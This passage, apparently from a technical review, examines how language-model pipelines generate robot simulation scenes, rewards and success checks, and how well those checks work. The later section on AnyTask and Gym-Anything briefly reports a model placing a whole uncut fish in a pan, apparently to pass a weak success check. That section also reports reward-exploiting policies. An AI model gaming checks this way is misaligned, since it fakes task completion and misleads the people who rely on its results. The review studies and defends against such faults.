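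The pipeline queries GPT-4 for an object's size and mass but not its friction, which affects whether the object slips out of the gripper. It also makes only rigid objects, so anything with a joint, including the microwave, still comes from PartNet-Mobility or a related collection that people built and labelled.

### Rewards written from a list of joints

Gen2Sim loads a random selection of assets, then uses a script to read their URDF files and describe them to the language model in text. The prompt also lists four functions that the reward code may call to get a part's position, the gripper's position, a joint's state and a joint's limits. It ends with examples of how to propose a task, divide it into steps and write a reward. Katara and colleagues report that one worked example, putting a cup in a microwave, was enough for the model to write tasks and rewards for hundreds of other assets.

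This method gives the language model exact names for everything it needs to measure, but restricts what a reward can measure. None of the four functions returns force or contact, so the code can't directly penalise a robot for slamming the door or scraping its arm along the microwave. The description also doesn't explain what the joint limits mean. It gives the microwave door's range as 0 to 1 without stating which value means shut, so the model has to guess or follow the example.

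That example is OpenMicrowaveDoor, whose reward, q − d, is the hinge position minus the gripper's distance from the handle. A robot that holds the handle with the door at q = 0.9 earns 0.9 per step, or 180 over 200 steps, compared with 200 if the door were fully open. If the success check allows an error of, say, 0.05, this robot fails at every step. A policy can therefore earn 90% of the available reward without ever succeeding, so a rising reward during training is weak evidence that the robot has learned the task.

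Katara and colleagues put this code in the prompt as a model answer, so the language model writes the reward and the success check together for each new task. If the new task is to close the microwave, the reward should be −q − d, and the check should test whether q is near 0. Suppose the language model copies too much of the example, keeping q − d as the reward and the upper limit in the success check. The scene starts with the door open and the gripper 0.4 m from the handle.

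| State | Correct reward | Faulty reward | Result of the faulty check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door open, gripper 0.4 m away | −1.4 | 0.6 | Success |
| Door open, gripper at the handle | −1.0 | 1.0 | Success |
| Door shut, gripper at the handle | 0 | 0 | Failure |

With the faulty code, the robot learns to go to the handle and keep the door open. The check records a success in every run, even when the robot does nothing. If a person had written the check separately, the success rate would have been zero and somebody would have looked for the reason. RoboGen is open to the same error, since an appendix to the paper shows a GPT-4 reply containing both the reward and the success check. Its published success rates avoid the problem because a person judged the runs.

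### What did Gen2Sim's robot learn?

Gen2Sim trains its policies with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and runs many copies of the scene in parallel on a graphics processor. The simulated robot is an arm with a two-fingered gripper, mounted on a moving base. The policy receives the exact position of each object and joint from the simulator instead of using a camera, and it returns a target position for the gripper. Other programs convert that target into motor commands.

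Gen2Sim also trains longer tasks step by step, but it links the steps differently from RoboGen. It trains the first step until the policy stops improving, then starts the next from states close to those in which the first ended. The robot thus practises putting the cup in with the door at several slightly different angles. This should make the next skill less fragile than one trained from a single best state, although nobody seems to have compared the two methods directly.

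Katara and colleagues report that the policies can solve their tasks once training has converged, and that robots learned long tasks in steps when a single reward for the whole task failed. They give no success rates for either claim, and do not state how many of the hundreds of generated tasks they used for training or how often training failed to converge. The project's website has videos of tasks with dishwashers, microwaves, an oven and a safe, and of a longer task involving a tennis ball, but a video shows only that a policy worked at least once. *Scaling up Robot Skill Learning with Generative Simulation* (Katara, 2024), a master's thesis that describes the project more fully, also omits these figures. Its only table lists the sizes and masses of generated objects.

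Katara and colleagues also tested Gen2Sim on a real robot. They built a simulated twin of a scene in their laboratory by detecting the objects and estimating their positions. They made new 3D models of the rigid objects from pictures and replaced each jointed object with the most similar one in PartNet-Mobility. They trained the skills in the twin, then copied the sequence of joint angles to the real arm, which completed the tasks. They do not report the number of attempts.

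The real arm replayed a recorded movement without reacting to what happened. If the actual door had been stiffer than the simulated one, or the cup had stood two centimetres to the left, the arm would have continued along the same path. The demonstration shows that the twin was accurate enough for a movement learned there to work in the same scene, but not that the policy itself transfers to the real world. Katara and colleagues write that for this they would have to vary the appearance and physics of each task widely, then train a new policy that works from camera images, using the simulated skills as examples. They left this for later work.

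### Are learned skills better than scripted ones?

Learning lets a pipeline attempt many tasks that a scripted robot cannot. RoboGen and Gen2Sim need only a score that rises as the task gets closer to completion, so the same method can teach a robot to turn a knob or open a safe. RoboGen also covers legged robots and soft materials, for which a general script would be very hard to write.

But a learned skill is weaker evidence that its task is valid than a success by GenSim's oracle. When the oracle fails, the cause is usually in the task code or the oracle's small set of movements, where a programmer can trace it. Reinforcement learning failures are harder to diagnose. RoboGen's 0.25 on "Open Microwave Door" could be due to a blocked door, a wrong reward, or too little training.

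Success is also harder to interpret. The oracle moves objects as its programmer intended, so a viewer knows what to expect. Reinforcement learning can settle on any movement that earns a high reward, even one that forces the door open with the robot's elbow or exploits an error in the simulator's physics. *GENSIM* published programs whose goals did not match their instructions, and a careful reader could find the mismatch by comparing the two. With a learned skill, the reader must also work out what behaviour the reward will produce, which is often difficult even for the person who wrote the reward. *RoboGen* describes checking learned skills on a large scale as an unsolved problem.

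These errors also weaken the filter that Xian and colleagues proposed, which discards tasks on which a trained policy does badly. The filter would probably discard "Open Microwave Door", a sensible task that the robot usually fails to learn, and keep the faulty version of closing the microwave, because its success check passes every run.

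## How does Holodeck build a room from a sentence?

Holodeck turns a phrase such as "music room" into a furnished room for a simulated robot. GPT-4 states where objects go relative to each other, for example that the coffee table goes in front of the sofa, and a search program works out the coordinates. In RoboGen, by contrast, GPT-4 gives each object's position as numbers. Yang and colleagues report that when a language model does this for a whole room of furniture, objects often end up inside each other or halfway through a wall.

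### From the floor plan to the furniture

Holodeck runs four modules in order. Each sends GPT-4 a description of the task, the format for the answer and a worked example. Building a home with k rooms takes 3 + 3k calls to GPT-4. With the late-2023 version of the model, a room cost about 20 cents and took about three minutes on a laptop.

The floor and wall module has GPT-4 write the four corners of each room, the wall height and a description of the materials. GPT-4 has to work with coordinates here, but only for a few rectangles. The prompt limits each side to between 3 and 8 metres and forbids overlapping rooms. Yang and colleagues added rules like these after GPT-4 repeatedly made mistakes such as creating very small rooms. To find a material, Holodeck compares GPT-4's description with pictures of 236 materials using CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture fits a text.

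Next, the doorway and window module gives GPT-4 a list of the rooms that share a wall. For each connection, GPT-4 chooses a door, an empty frame or no wall at all, and sets the width to one or two metres. A request for wheelchair access, for example, produces wider doors. GPT-4 also chooses the windows.

The object selection module then has GPT-4 list at least ten kinds of large object and some smaller ones to go on top of them. Each large object has a description and a size, such as "multi-level cat tower, 60 × 60 × 180 (cm)". Holodeck looks for the closest match among 51,464 assets, mostly from Objaverse. GPT-4V had already labelled these with a description, a size, a mass and the side that counts as the front. Each candidate gets the score

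M = 100V + T − 10S

where V is CLIP's score for the best of three pictures of the asset, T is the similarity between the two written descriptions, and S is the average difference in width, depth and height.

Suppose V and T have a maximum of 1 and S is in metres, a unit Yang and colleagues do not specify. A cat tower measuring 50 × 50 × 150 cm would have S = (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3)/3 ≈ 0.17 and lose 1.7 points. An increase of 0.02 in V would more than offset that loss. T can add only one point, so the match depends mostly on the pictures, although Yang and colleagues call the text score crucial for finding the right kind of object. The library also lacks some objects, such as a dental X-ray machine, so Holodeck cannot furnish a dentist's surgery properly.

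### Why a solver chooses the coordinates

The layout module offers GPT-4 ten relations, which Yang and colleagues call soft constraints because the final layout may break some of them:

- at the edge of the room, or in the middle,
- near another object, or far from it,
- in front of it, beside it, above it, or on top of it,
- centre-aligned with it,
- facing it.

"Above" is for things that hang on a wall, such as a picture over a sofa. "On top of" is for small objects, which the simulator, AI2-THOR, drops at random spots on the surface below. The other eight apply to furniture on the floor. Every layout must also satisfy two hard constraints, that objects don't overlap and that they stay inside the room.

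Language models can get spatial relations right more easily than coordinates. "In front of the sofa" applies to a sofa of any width in a room of any size, while the correct coordinates depend on both. GPT-4 can therefore choose relations using what it has learned from text about how people arrange furniture, and the solver can compute the coordinates.

A small example shows how the solver works. Suppose a living room is four metres square and GPT-4 has asked for three objects:

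- a sofa at the edge of the room,
- a coffee table in front of the sofa, near it and centre-aligned with it,
- an armchair beside the coffee table, near it and facing it.

"Near" means more than 50 cm but less than 150 cm apart, measured here as the gap between the two objects. The sofa is 2 m wide and 1 m deep, the table is 0.8 m by 0.6 m, and the armchair is 1 m square. For simplicity, the solver in this example tries only positions on a 50 cm grid, measured from one corner of the room. It first places the sofa, the anchor object, against the middle of one wall with its centre at (2.0, 0.5), then places the table and armchair.

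| Object | Centre (m) | Hard constraints | Soft constraints met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee table | (2.0, 1.0) | Rejected: overlaps the sofa by 30 cm | – |
| Coffee table | (2.0, 1.5) | Passes | 2 of 3: the gap is only 20 cm |
| Coffee table | (2.0, 2.0) | Passes | 3 of 3: the gap is 70 cm |
| Armchair | (4.0, 2.0) | Rejected: half of it is outside the room | – |
| Armchair | (3.5, 2.0) | Passes | 3 of 3: the gap is 60 cm |

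The solver accepts the table at (2.0, 2.0) and the armchair at (3.5, 2.0), facing the table. If no position worked for the armchair, the solver could try another position for the table. This is a depth-first search, which extends one arrangement as far as it can before changing an earlier choice.

Even this coarse grid has 81 positions, and an object can face four ways, so each object has 324 possible placements. That makes 34 million combinations for three objects and about 10²⁵ for ten. The hard constraints eliminate many of them, but the solver still cannot try all the rest. It stops after 30 seconds and returns the layout it has found that meets the most soft constraints. If it found no legal position for an object GPT-4 proposed, it leaves that object out of the room.

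The solver treats each piece of furniture as a rectangle seen from above, so a cupboard 10 cm from a bed passes both hard constraints even though its door cannot open. The "facing" constraint depends on which side of the asset is labeled as the front. If GPT-4V labeled the back of a chair as its front, the solver would turn the chair's back to the desk and count the constraint as met.

### Do people like the rooms?

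Yang and colleagues recruited 680 graduate students for three studies. In one, raters compared 120 pairs of bathrooms, bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms, each with one room from Holodeck and one from the rule-based ProcTHOR. Both systems could use the same Objaverse assets. Raters preferred Holodeck's room overall in 64.4% of judgements, its choice of objects in 59.8% and its layout in 56.9%. They saw only a picture from above, so they could judge how plausible a room looked but not whether its objects worked, such as whether a cupboard could open.

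Another study covered 52 kinds of room, including museums, bakeries and casinos, with five examples of each. Raters also saw a video of each room and scored it from 1 to 5. In 28 of the 52 kinds, Holodeck's rooms scored higher than ProcTHOR's homes. ProcTHOR cannot make most of these kinds of room, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of quality. Holodeck did worse on places with complex layouts, such as restaurants.

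The third study tested the layout method. Yang and colleagues kept the objects in each room the same, arranged them using four methods and had people rank the results. A layout scores 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and 1/4 for fourth. The average of these scores is the mean reciprocal rank, which would be about 0.52 for every method if people ranked at random.

| Layout method | Mean reciprocal rank |
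|---|---|
| Relations from GPT-4, coordinates from the solver | 0.706 |
| All objects along the walls | 0.645 |
| Random positions without collisions | 0.369 |
| Coordinates from GPT-4 | 0.364 |

Raters scored layouts that used GPT-4's own coordinates no higher than random placement. But the random method avoided collisions, while nothing corrected GPT-4's coordinates. Raters were told to consider collisions and objects outside the room, so the low score may mostly reflect those errors. A fairer test would have moved each object from GPT-4's coordinates to the nearest legal position, but Yang and colleagues did not try this. They also tested a 2023 model, and newer ones may be better at geometry.

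Pushing everything against the walls scored almost as well as the full method, and the two were nearly equal in kitchens (0.655 and 0.654). GPT-4 is prompted to prefer the edge of the room, so part of Holodeck's lead over random placement probably comes from that rule. The other relations account for the rest, which averages at most 0.061.

### Objects, layout and finding a piano

Yang and colleagues tested whether the rooms were useful for training by using them to teach a simulated robot to find named objects. They started with a policy trained in ProcTHOR homes to find 16 types of object. For each of five new kinds of room, they generated 100 scenes with Holodeck and continued training the policy in them. Two professional artists built the ten test scenes by hand, two for each kind of room, with 92 types of object such as pianos and treadmills.

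For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the policy in ProcTHOR scenes with objects similar to those Holodeck chose, but without Holodeck's layouts.

| Test rooms | Success before further training | Holodeck's objects only | Full Holodeck scenes | Difference due to layout (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 8.77% | 18.42% | 25.05% | +6.63 |
| Daycare | 2.87% | 8.99% | 15.61% | +6.62 |
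| Music room | 6.17% | 25.69% | 31.08% | +5.39 |
| Gym | 0.68% | 18.79% | 18.40% | −0.39 |
| Arcade | 2.06% | 13.21% | 11.84% | −1.37 |
| Average | 4.11% | 17.02% | 20.40% | +3.38 |

The original policy was barely better than random movement, which succeeded 3.71% of the time. Full Holodeck scenes raised its success rate by 16.29 points. Of these, 12.91 points (79%) came with the choice of objects and 3.38 points (21%) with the layout.

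The 79% probably overstates the effect of the objects alone. Both copies of the policy trained for an extra 50 million steps, but no copy spent those steps in ordinary ProcTHOR homes, so some of the 12.91 points may come from the additional training. The layout figure does not have this problem because both copies trained equally long, but it is based on ten test scenes. Layout helped in three kinds of room and made little difference in the other two.

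Layout also seems to have helped the robot take shorter routes. Yang and colleagues report a second score that weights each success by how close the robot's route was to the shortest possible one. Dividing the average score by the average success rate gives about 0.62 for full Holodeck scenes and 0.55 for the scenes with only its objects. In both the artists' music room and Holodeck's version, the piano, cellos and violin cases stand close together. A robot that has learned this arrangement can look for the piano near the cellos.

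Holodeck's scenes served only for training here, and the scenes that measured the result were the artists' own.

### MolmoSpaces

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), where several of Holodeck's developers worked, has since used the method on a much larger scale. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of more than 230,000 indoor scenes for training and testing robots. A language model designed slightly under half of them.

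| Scene set | Number of scenes | How Ai2 made them | Pass rate for moving joints |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTwin | 1 | By hand, as a copy of a real kitchen | – |
| MSCrafted | 120 | By hand | 99.1% |
| MSProc | 12,000 | Rules | 97.4% |
| MSProcObja | 110,000 | Rules, with added Objaverse objects | 93.7% |
| MSMultiType | 110,000 | Language model, with an extended Holodeck | 65.2% |

To make MSMultiType, the researchers combined 101 types of place with 546 types of room. They added a short description of an imaginary person, such as a collector of vinyl records, to 90% of the prompts so that two waiting rooms would not look alike. They more than doubled the number of assets, to about 129,000.

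The solver also has a new "grid" relation for places such as classrooms that need rows of identical furniture. The solver tries different numbers of rows and columns and looks for a spot where the whole block fits. If it finds none, it tries again with fewer objects.

Kim and colleagues then used a physics simulator to test whether objects in the scenes stayed still, did not intersect and could be lifted. MSMultiType passed each of these tests at least 93% of the time. It did far worse than the other sets on the test in the last column of the table, which required doors, drawers and other jointed parts to move through at least 70% of their range. Kim and colleagues inspected failures by hand and attributed most of them to the layout. The solver favours clear paths between a room's doors, which presumably leaves less space for cupboards to open. Holodeck's hard constraints cannot prevent this,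 because they apply only to furniture with its doors shut.

For their benchmark, Kim and colleagues keep only tasks the robot can physically do. They recommend hand-made scenes for opening and closing furniture, and rule-generated scenes for opening room doors and for most tasks that involve moving objects. MSMultiType versions of these tasks exist but are not the recommended ones.

In the benchmark's most prominent result, policies' scores for picking up objects in simulation had a correlation of 0.96 with their scores on real robots. This is encouraging for the benchmark as a whole, although the comparison covered only a handful of policies. It is weak evidence about rooms designed by a language model, because the scenes recommended for this task are not among them.

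MolmoSpaces also uses a language model to propose longer chores, such as opening a fridge, taking something out and putting it elsewhere. The model builds the success check for each chore by combining simple checks from a fixed set that people wrote. It can still combine them wrongly, but it has less room for error than the model in Gen2Sim, which writes the check from scratch.

### MolmoBot

*MolmoB0T* (2026), another Ai2 paper, describes robot policies trained entirely on simulated demonstrations in MolmoSpaces scenes. The pipeline adds objects to a finished room, varies the lighting, textures, friction and camera positions, and has a scripted planner carry out the task. It discards failed attempts. The researchers collected 1.7 million demonstrations, at one or two cents each, in 94,200 scenes.

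It is unclear how many of those scenes a language model designed. Ai2 names Holodeck as a source of MolmoSpaces, and the pool of more than 200,000 scenes available for MolmoBot must include some of Holodeck's, because the other sets add up to only about 122,000. But the 94,200 scenes used could all have come from those other sets, and *MolmoB0T* breaks the total down by robot and task, not by scene set. The language model's contribution was limited in any case, because people defined the tasks and success checks and wrote the planners.

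The main test on real hardware used a Franka arm in a kitchen, a workroom, a bedroom and an office. The robot had to put a named object in or on a container, such as a banana in a bowl. The comparison policies were π0 and π0.5, two vision-language-action models trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-robot data. Each policy had 120 trials, 30 of them in the kitchen.

| Policy | Training data | Success in all four rooms | Success in the kitchen |
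|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | Simulated | 79.2% | 70.0% |
| MolmoBot-Pi0 (same design as π0) | Simulated | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| π0.5 | Real | 39.2% | 63.3% |
| π0 | Real | 9.2% | 20.0% |

MolmoBot, which had no training on a real robot, succeeded twice as often as π0.5. GenSim's policies had failed all 120 of their real trials without such training, though with a different robot and different tasks. The comparison between MolmoBot-Pi0 and π0 is the best evidence that the simulated data caused MolmoBot's higher success rate, because the two policies have the same design.

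The size of MolmoBot's lead depends partly on the camera. In the kitchen, the camera was over the robot's shoulder, as it usually is in the real data that π0 and π0.5 learned from. MolmoBot succeeded there in 21 of 30 trials and π0.5 in 19, a difference too small to rank them. MolmoBot had trained with the camera in many random positions, which helps explain why it did so much better in the other rooms.

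Opening doors was harder. A version of MolmoBot trained only for this task succeeded in 77.7% of simulated trials. On three real doors, a different, wheeled robot grasped the handle in four of nine trials and opened the door in two. Hardware faults spoiled several of these attempts, so the real-world success rate is very uncertain.

The researchers also tested whether training in a greater variety of rooms made the policy better at picking up objects. They varied the number of scenes while keeping the number of demonstrations at 50,000. The number of scenes had little effect, while more demonstrations in the same scenes did help. Each scene contains several rooms, so even the smallest set offered some variety. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that a language model's more unusual rooms would improve a policy for picking things up. Such rooms are more likely to matter for navigation,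 where the robot has to use a room's layout to find its target.

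## How do newer pipelines check and repair what the model writes?

MolmoBot's pipeline could discard failed attempts automatically because people had written its success checks. When a language model writes the robot's program and nobody supplies a separate check, a pipeline may detect only that the program ran to the end. In *V-CAGE*, Liu, Wang and Ye (2026) call a run a silent failure when the code finishes without an error but the robot does not achieve the goal. For example, a bottle may slip from the gripper, or a finger may miss a switch by a few millimetres. A policy that imitates the run with the dropped bottle learns to move an empty gripper to the shelf and open it.

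### Looking at the result

V-CAGE builds long tasks out of short ones. Given an instruction such as "get ready for work", a language model lists subtasks, and each becomes a call to a prepared movement template. After every subtask the simulator renders an image. Gemini 3, a vision-language model from Google, compares the image with the description of the subtask and returns a verdict φ, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. V-CAGE keeps a run of k subtasks only if

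φ₁ × φ₂ × … × φₖ = 1

If the judge gives any subtask a zero, V-CAGE ends the attempt and resets the scene without trying to repair the run, so longer tasks need more attempts. If each subtask succeeds 80% of the time, a run of six succeeds 26% of the time. If the judge also rejects one in ten successful subtasks, V-CAGE keeps 14% of attempts.

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues reported that policies trained on V-CAGE data succeeded in 64.58% of attempts on average across 35 tasks, compared with 46.86% for policies trained on data from a simpler pipeline. The simpler pipeline lacked both the visual check and V-CAGE's method for placing objects, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the check. It was also a weak baseline because it counted every run without an error or a crash as a success. GenSim required its oracle to collect the full reward, which would have detected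 a dropped block without using images.

Liu, Wang and Ye (2026), in a second *V-CAGE* paper from April, tested the two parts separately. In this version, V-CAGE scatters objects on a table, renders the table from above and has an image-editing model redraw the picture with the objects where the task needs them. Other vision models find the objects in the new picture, and the pipeline converts their positions back into simulator coordinates. The drawing is imprecise, so an optimiser then moves the objects to minimise

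J = λ₁ · overlap + λ₂ · displacement + λ₃ · overshoot

Here displacement is the distance from the drawn position, overshoot is how far an object extends past the edge of the workspace, and the λs are weights. This separates colliding objects while changing the layout as little as possible.

A subtask produces no data unless the robot completes it at least once. The method raised the number of subtasks that met this low standard from 53 with random placement to 79, out of 105. Inside a cabinet, where space is tight, the number rose from none to six out of nine.

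The visual check was tested on five long tasks. Without the check, 45% of generated runs were correct for picking up blocks, 64% for a shop checkout, 73% for sorting objects into drawers, 82% for packing bread and 100% for packing stationery. With the check, every run that Gemini 3 approved was correct.

That perfect score probably comes from very few runs. All the percentages are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests batches of 11 runs per task. If Gemini 3 judged those batches, it had 15 bad runs to catch, and a judge that misses one bad run in ten would still catch all 15 about a fifth of the time. Liu and colleagues do not report how many good runs Gemini 3 rejected, or how they established which runs were correct.

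Visual judges have done worse in larger tests. Li and colleagues cite FailBench, on which the best of 13 judges reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge recognises, so guessing scores 0.5. Li and colleagues also report that the visual judge in RoboTwin 2.0, another data generator, judged only 43% of 130 selected sequences correctly.

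Even an imperfect judge can improve a dataset. In the V-CAGE test, 73% of the unfiltered runs were correct, assuming each task had the same number of runs. If a judge correctly identified 77% of successes and 77% of failures, 90% of the runs it approved would be correct, but it would also discard 23% of the good runs.

The April paper also includes a trial in which a real two-armed robot had to put four blocks on a plate. A policy trained on ten real demonstrations succeeded in 4 of 20 attempts, and one also trained on 250 V-CAGE runs succeeded in 11. The trial included no policy trained on unfiltered V-CAGE runs, so it supports using the simulated data but provides little evidence of the check's effect.

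### Revising a scene instead of discarding it

A coding agent can run the code it writes and use the resulting error messages, object positions and images to revise code that fails a check. *SIMWORLD STUDIO* (2026) describes such an agent, SimCoder, which builds outdoor scenes in the game engine Unreal Engine 5. SimCoder uses 14 tools to place, move, delete and inspect objects or run other code in the engine.

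Two verifiers give SimCoder feedback. A rule-based verifier runs after every change and looks for objects that overlap, float in the air or lie outside the scene. A visual verifier runs after a larger block of work. It sends six screenshots and the original request to a vision-language model, which returns a pass or a list of problems. SimCoder then has at most three rounds of visual checks to pass.

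A published log records the loop building a maze of shipping containers, on a slightly different schedule in which both checks run after each round of building. SimCoder, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, began with two parallel containers and a third across the end. The visual judge scored this 4.5 out of 10, and its feedback was to add branching paths. The agent added a junction, which raised the score to 5.5, and deleted a container that the rule-based check had found overlapping another. Adding a diagonal obstacle raised the score to 6.5. In the fourth round the agent built two dead ends, but the software looked for the screenshot in the wrong place and recorded no visual score.

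The overlap rule is simple. It draws a box around each object with sides parallel to the x and y axes, and reports a collision between objects a and b if

|xₐ − x_b| < eₐ + e_b

and the same holds for y, where x is the centre of a box and e is half its length. The rule errs on the side of caution. A container 12 m long and 2.4 m wide covers 29 square metres of ground, but when it stands at 45 degrees its box covers 104. SimCoder may therefore have to move something that stands harmlessly in an empty corner of the box.

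SimWorld Studio turns a finished scene into a task using a navigation map, which marks the ground where the robot can move. The pipeline picks a start and a goal in the same connected area of the map, and the success check measures the distance between the robot and the target. If the map matches the scene, a path from start to goal must exist, so a missing path cannot explain a failure. This guarantee covers only movement over the ground, not whether a gripper can reach a cup on a shelf or whether the object at the goal is the bench named in the instruction.

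*SIMWORLD STUDIO* reports an overall quality score on nine scenes as the developers added one component at a time. A coding agent without special tools scored 0.16. Adding the tools raised the score to 0.45, and adding the verification loop raised it to 0.55. The score reached 0.76 with a library where SimCoder saves procedures that worked. But results for individual models are mixed. The table below averages scores for four language models on easy, medium and hard scenes, with and without verification.

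| Measure | Judged by | Without verification | With verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from collisions | Rule | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Match with the request | Vision-language model | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Correct number of objects | Rule | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The fall in the last row comes mostly from one easy scene, so it may be chance. The rise in the middle row is harder to interpret because visual judges both guide the agent's revisions during construction and score the result, so part of the improvement could come from fitting scenes to the judges' biases. The collision score does not depend on those biases, and it supports a modest benefit from the revision loop.

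### Debugging against a recording

*DemoFoundry* can check some of its simulated scenes against real recordings. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) needed matching pairs of real and simulated videos to train a video model that makes plain simulator footage look realistic. They took real robot recordings from four public datasets and had GPT-6 Astra rebuild each scene in a simulator. The agent then replays the recorded robot commands in the rebuilt scene and compares the outlines of the objects in the two videos.

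The agreement score is the area where the two outlines overlap, divided by the total area they cover. If a box appears as a square 10 cm wide and the simulated box is 1 cm too far to the left, the score is 9/11, or 0.82. At 2 cm, it is 8/12, or 0.67. DemoFoundry requires at least 0.80 for every visible object, in every camera view and at every moment it checks. A failed comparison shows which object, view and moment didn't match, and the agent changes the object's shape, size or starting position and tries again.

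Only 33.1% of the episodes passed on the first replay, and three rounds of repair raised this to 39.7%. The agent rescued about a tenth of the episodes that had failed, and DemoFoundry discarded the rest. The rate is low partly because one misplaced object is enough to fail an episode. The replay also tests physics, but only for objects that the robot touches. The recorded commands move only the robot, and contact in the simulator moves everything else, so a box with the wrong friction may slide too far and fail the comparison.

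A new task has no recording to compare with. The agent rebuilds the scene from a reference image and writes a program using tools that locate objects, suggest grasps and plan movements. If a trial run stops with an error or fails its completion check, the agent revises the program. The finished program looks up each object's current position, so it can run again with the objects rearranged. DemoFoundry keeps only the successful runs. Writing the program cost about $9 per task. Wang and colleagues do not explain who writes the completion check or how they tested it.

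They trained the vision-language-action model π0.5 on this data and tried it on three real tasks, 30 times each.

| Training data per task | Successes in 90 trials |
|---|---|
| 50 simulated runs with plain simulator images | 25 (28%) |
| The same 50 runs with realistic images | 54 (60%) |
| 50 human demonstrations | 56 (62%) |
| 50 human demonstrations and 100 DemoFoundry runs | 74 (82%) |

The generated runs were about as useful as the same number of human demonstrations. Both simulated conditions used runs that had passed the same check, so the images account for the increase from 25 to 54 successes. The experiment does not measure what the debugging loop contributed.

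The realistic images are also rendered after the simulator's success check, so the check cannot detect mismatches between the video and the simulation. In a separate measurement, about 95% of contact events in the rendered videos involved the right object and came within half a second of the simulated event. In the rest, the video might show the gripper closing at a different moment from the one in the policy's action data.

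### When the model writes the success check as well

Li and colleagues report that in AnyTask, a 2025 pipeline by Gong and colleagues, the language model writes the scene setup code, a success check, a reward function and a scripted policy. It writes the success check before the reward and the policy, which presumably makes it harder to fit the check to what the policy does. The code for the scene and the check ran without errors in 64% to 96% of tasks, depending on the model and the prompt.

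Policies trained on AnyTask's data succeeded in 44% of attempts on eight real tasks without any real training data. GenSim2 had reached 42.5% on eight tasks of its own, also without real data, but the tasks and robots differ too much to rank the two. AnyTask's result shows that its generated data was good enough to teach skills that work outside the simulator, but not that the individual success checks were right, because a policy can learn even if some runs are mislabelled. In one case, a robot trained through AnyTask's search for a good reward learned to push an object it was supposed to pick up.

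Gym-Anything for Robotics (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) puts more effort into finding such faults. Coding agents build a whole simulation, and other agents audit it over three rounds. One auditor tries to break the simulation using only actions the robot is allowed to take. A policy trained by reinforcement learning would exploit the same faults if they led to reward, so it helps to have an agent look for them first. Li and colleagues report that this auditor found a real defect in about three quarters of the 25 simulations.

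The finding shows how many faults the builders missed, but the auditor may have missed some too. The three-quarters figure is not comparable to the much lower 12% of tasks that RoboGen's developers found faulty when they checked by hand. Gym-Anything's simulations are larger, and an adversary that can act in the scene will find faults that a person reading a task description would not.

Aggarwal and Welleck also require the success check to compute its result from the simulation's physical state and always give the same result for the same state, which rules out a vision-language model as judge. In a fish-filleting task, a model put the whole uncut fish into the target pan, apparently in an attempt to pass a less thorough check. The check gave it no reward. A visual judge might have reached the same verdict, but that verdict could have varied with the camera angle.

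### What each check can catch

Li and colleagues group the checks by three questions: whether the generated world runs, whether a robot can complete the task, and whether completing it means what the writer intended. The table subdivides the checks by the errors a pipeline is likely to find.

| Check | How a pipeline does it | Example of an error it catches | Example of an error that still passes |
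|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Parse the code and the URDF files | A missing bracket, or the same part listed twice | A goal that names the wrong object |
| Runtime | Load the scene and run the program | A missing asset file | A gripper that closes on air |
| Physical stability | Look for overlaps and unsupported objects, and move the joints | A cup that starts halfway inside the table | A cup that stands firmly in the path of a door |
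| Reachability | Use a navigation map, or have a planner, script or policy attempt the task | A shelf beyond the robot's reach | A task that the robot can do but that differs from its instruction |
| Agreement between instruction and scene | Have a person or a vision-language model compare images with the text | A request for a red mug where all the mugs are blue | A mismatch that the camera does not show |
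| Correctness of the success check | Compare its verdicts with another judge's, and try to pass it without doing the task | A check that accepts an uncut fish | A misreading that both judges share |

The early checks take little compute and still find many errors. *GENSIM* already reported separate pass rates for syntax, runtime and completion. Assets need checking as much as task code does. Of the URDF files produced by URDFormer, an earlier asset generator, 59.1% contained syntax errors, repeated parts or parts connected in a loop. A file that parses can still describe a cupboard whose door cuts through its own frame. Artisan, a 2026 system, adds review agents and collision tests in a physics simulator. Its rate of such collisions during single-joint movement was 1.7%, compared with 45.5% for an earlier generator using the same language model.

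Reachability differs from the other checks because a pass is much more informative than a failure. A pipeline that discards every failure loses hard tasks along with impossible ones, as with RoboGen's microwave door. A navigation map avoids this problem, but manipulation has no equally simple method.

How a simulation looks is a poor guide to whether it works. In Video2World, a benchmark that has coding agents rebuild the contents of a video as a simulator, the agent that produced the most accurate object shapes did not produce the simulators that completed the most tasks. The best agent's simulators completed 25.5% of tasks, compared with 58.8% for a reference built with human help and additional information.

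Separate checks also help a coding agent find where to make the repair. If a stack of plates is unstable, the agent needs to change the scene, and if the verdict is wrong, it needs to change the success check. But a repair can cause a new error elsewhere. Suppose the robot cannot reach the top shelf, so the agent moves the target to the shelf below. The task now passes the reachability check, but the instruction still names the top shelf. The pipeline therefore has to compare the instruction with the scene again after every such repair.

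### Can a model find its own mistakes?

A model that misinterprets a task may repeat the mistake when it judges the result, so these checks can miss it. Suppose the instruction is "put the spoon to the left of the plate" and the simulator's y axis points left, but the model treats it as pointing right. It writes a success check that requires the spoon to have a smaller y than the plate, and then a program that puts the spoon there. The code runs, the spoon lies still, the robot can reach the spot, and the success check passes, even though the spoon is to the right of the plate.

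The reliability of a check depends on what the judge sees as well as which model does the judging. A model that reviews its own code will probably repeat its mistake about the axis. An image gives it a better chance because it shows where the spoon is without reference to the y-axis. The model can still go wrong if the camera faces the robot, since left in the image is then the robot's right.

The pipelines answer the objection in several ways. AnyTask has a vision-language model judge the runs and monitors how often it agrees with the generated success check. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence if both misread the task in the same way. Agentic Skill Discovery, a related system, uses an independent vision-language model for the same purpose. The January version of V-CAGE used Huawei's Pangu as the planner and Google's Gemini 3 as the judge, so the two were unlikely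 to miss exactly the same errors. SimWorld Studio used Claude as the visual judge even when another version of Claude had built the scene. Its maze run used a separate session for evaluation, which keeps the builder's reasoning from influencing the judge but doesn't correct errors that both models have learned.

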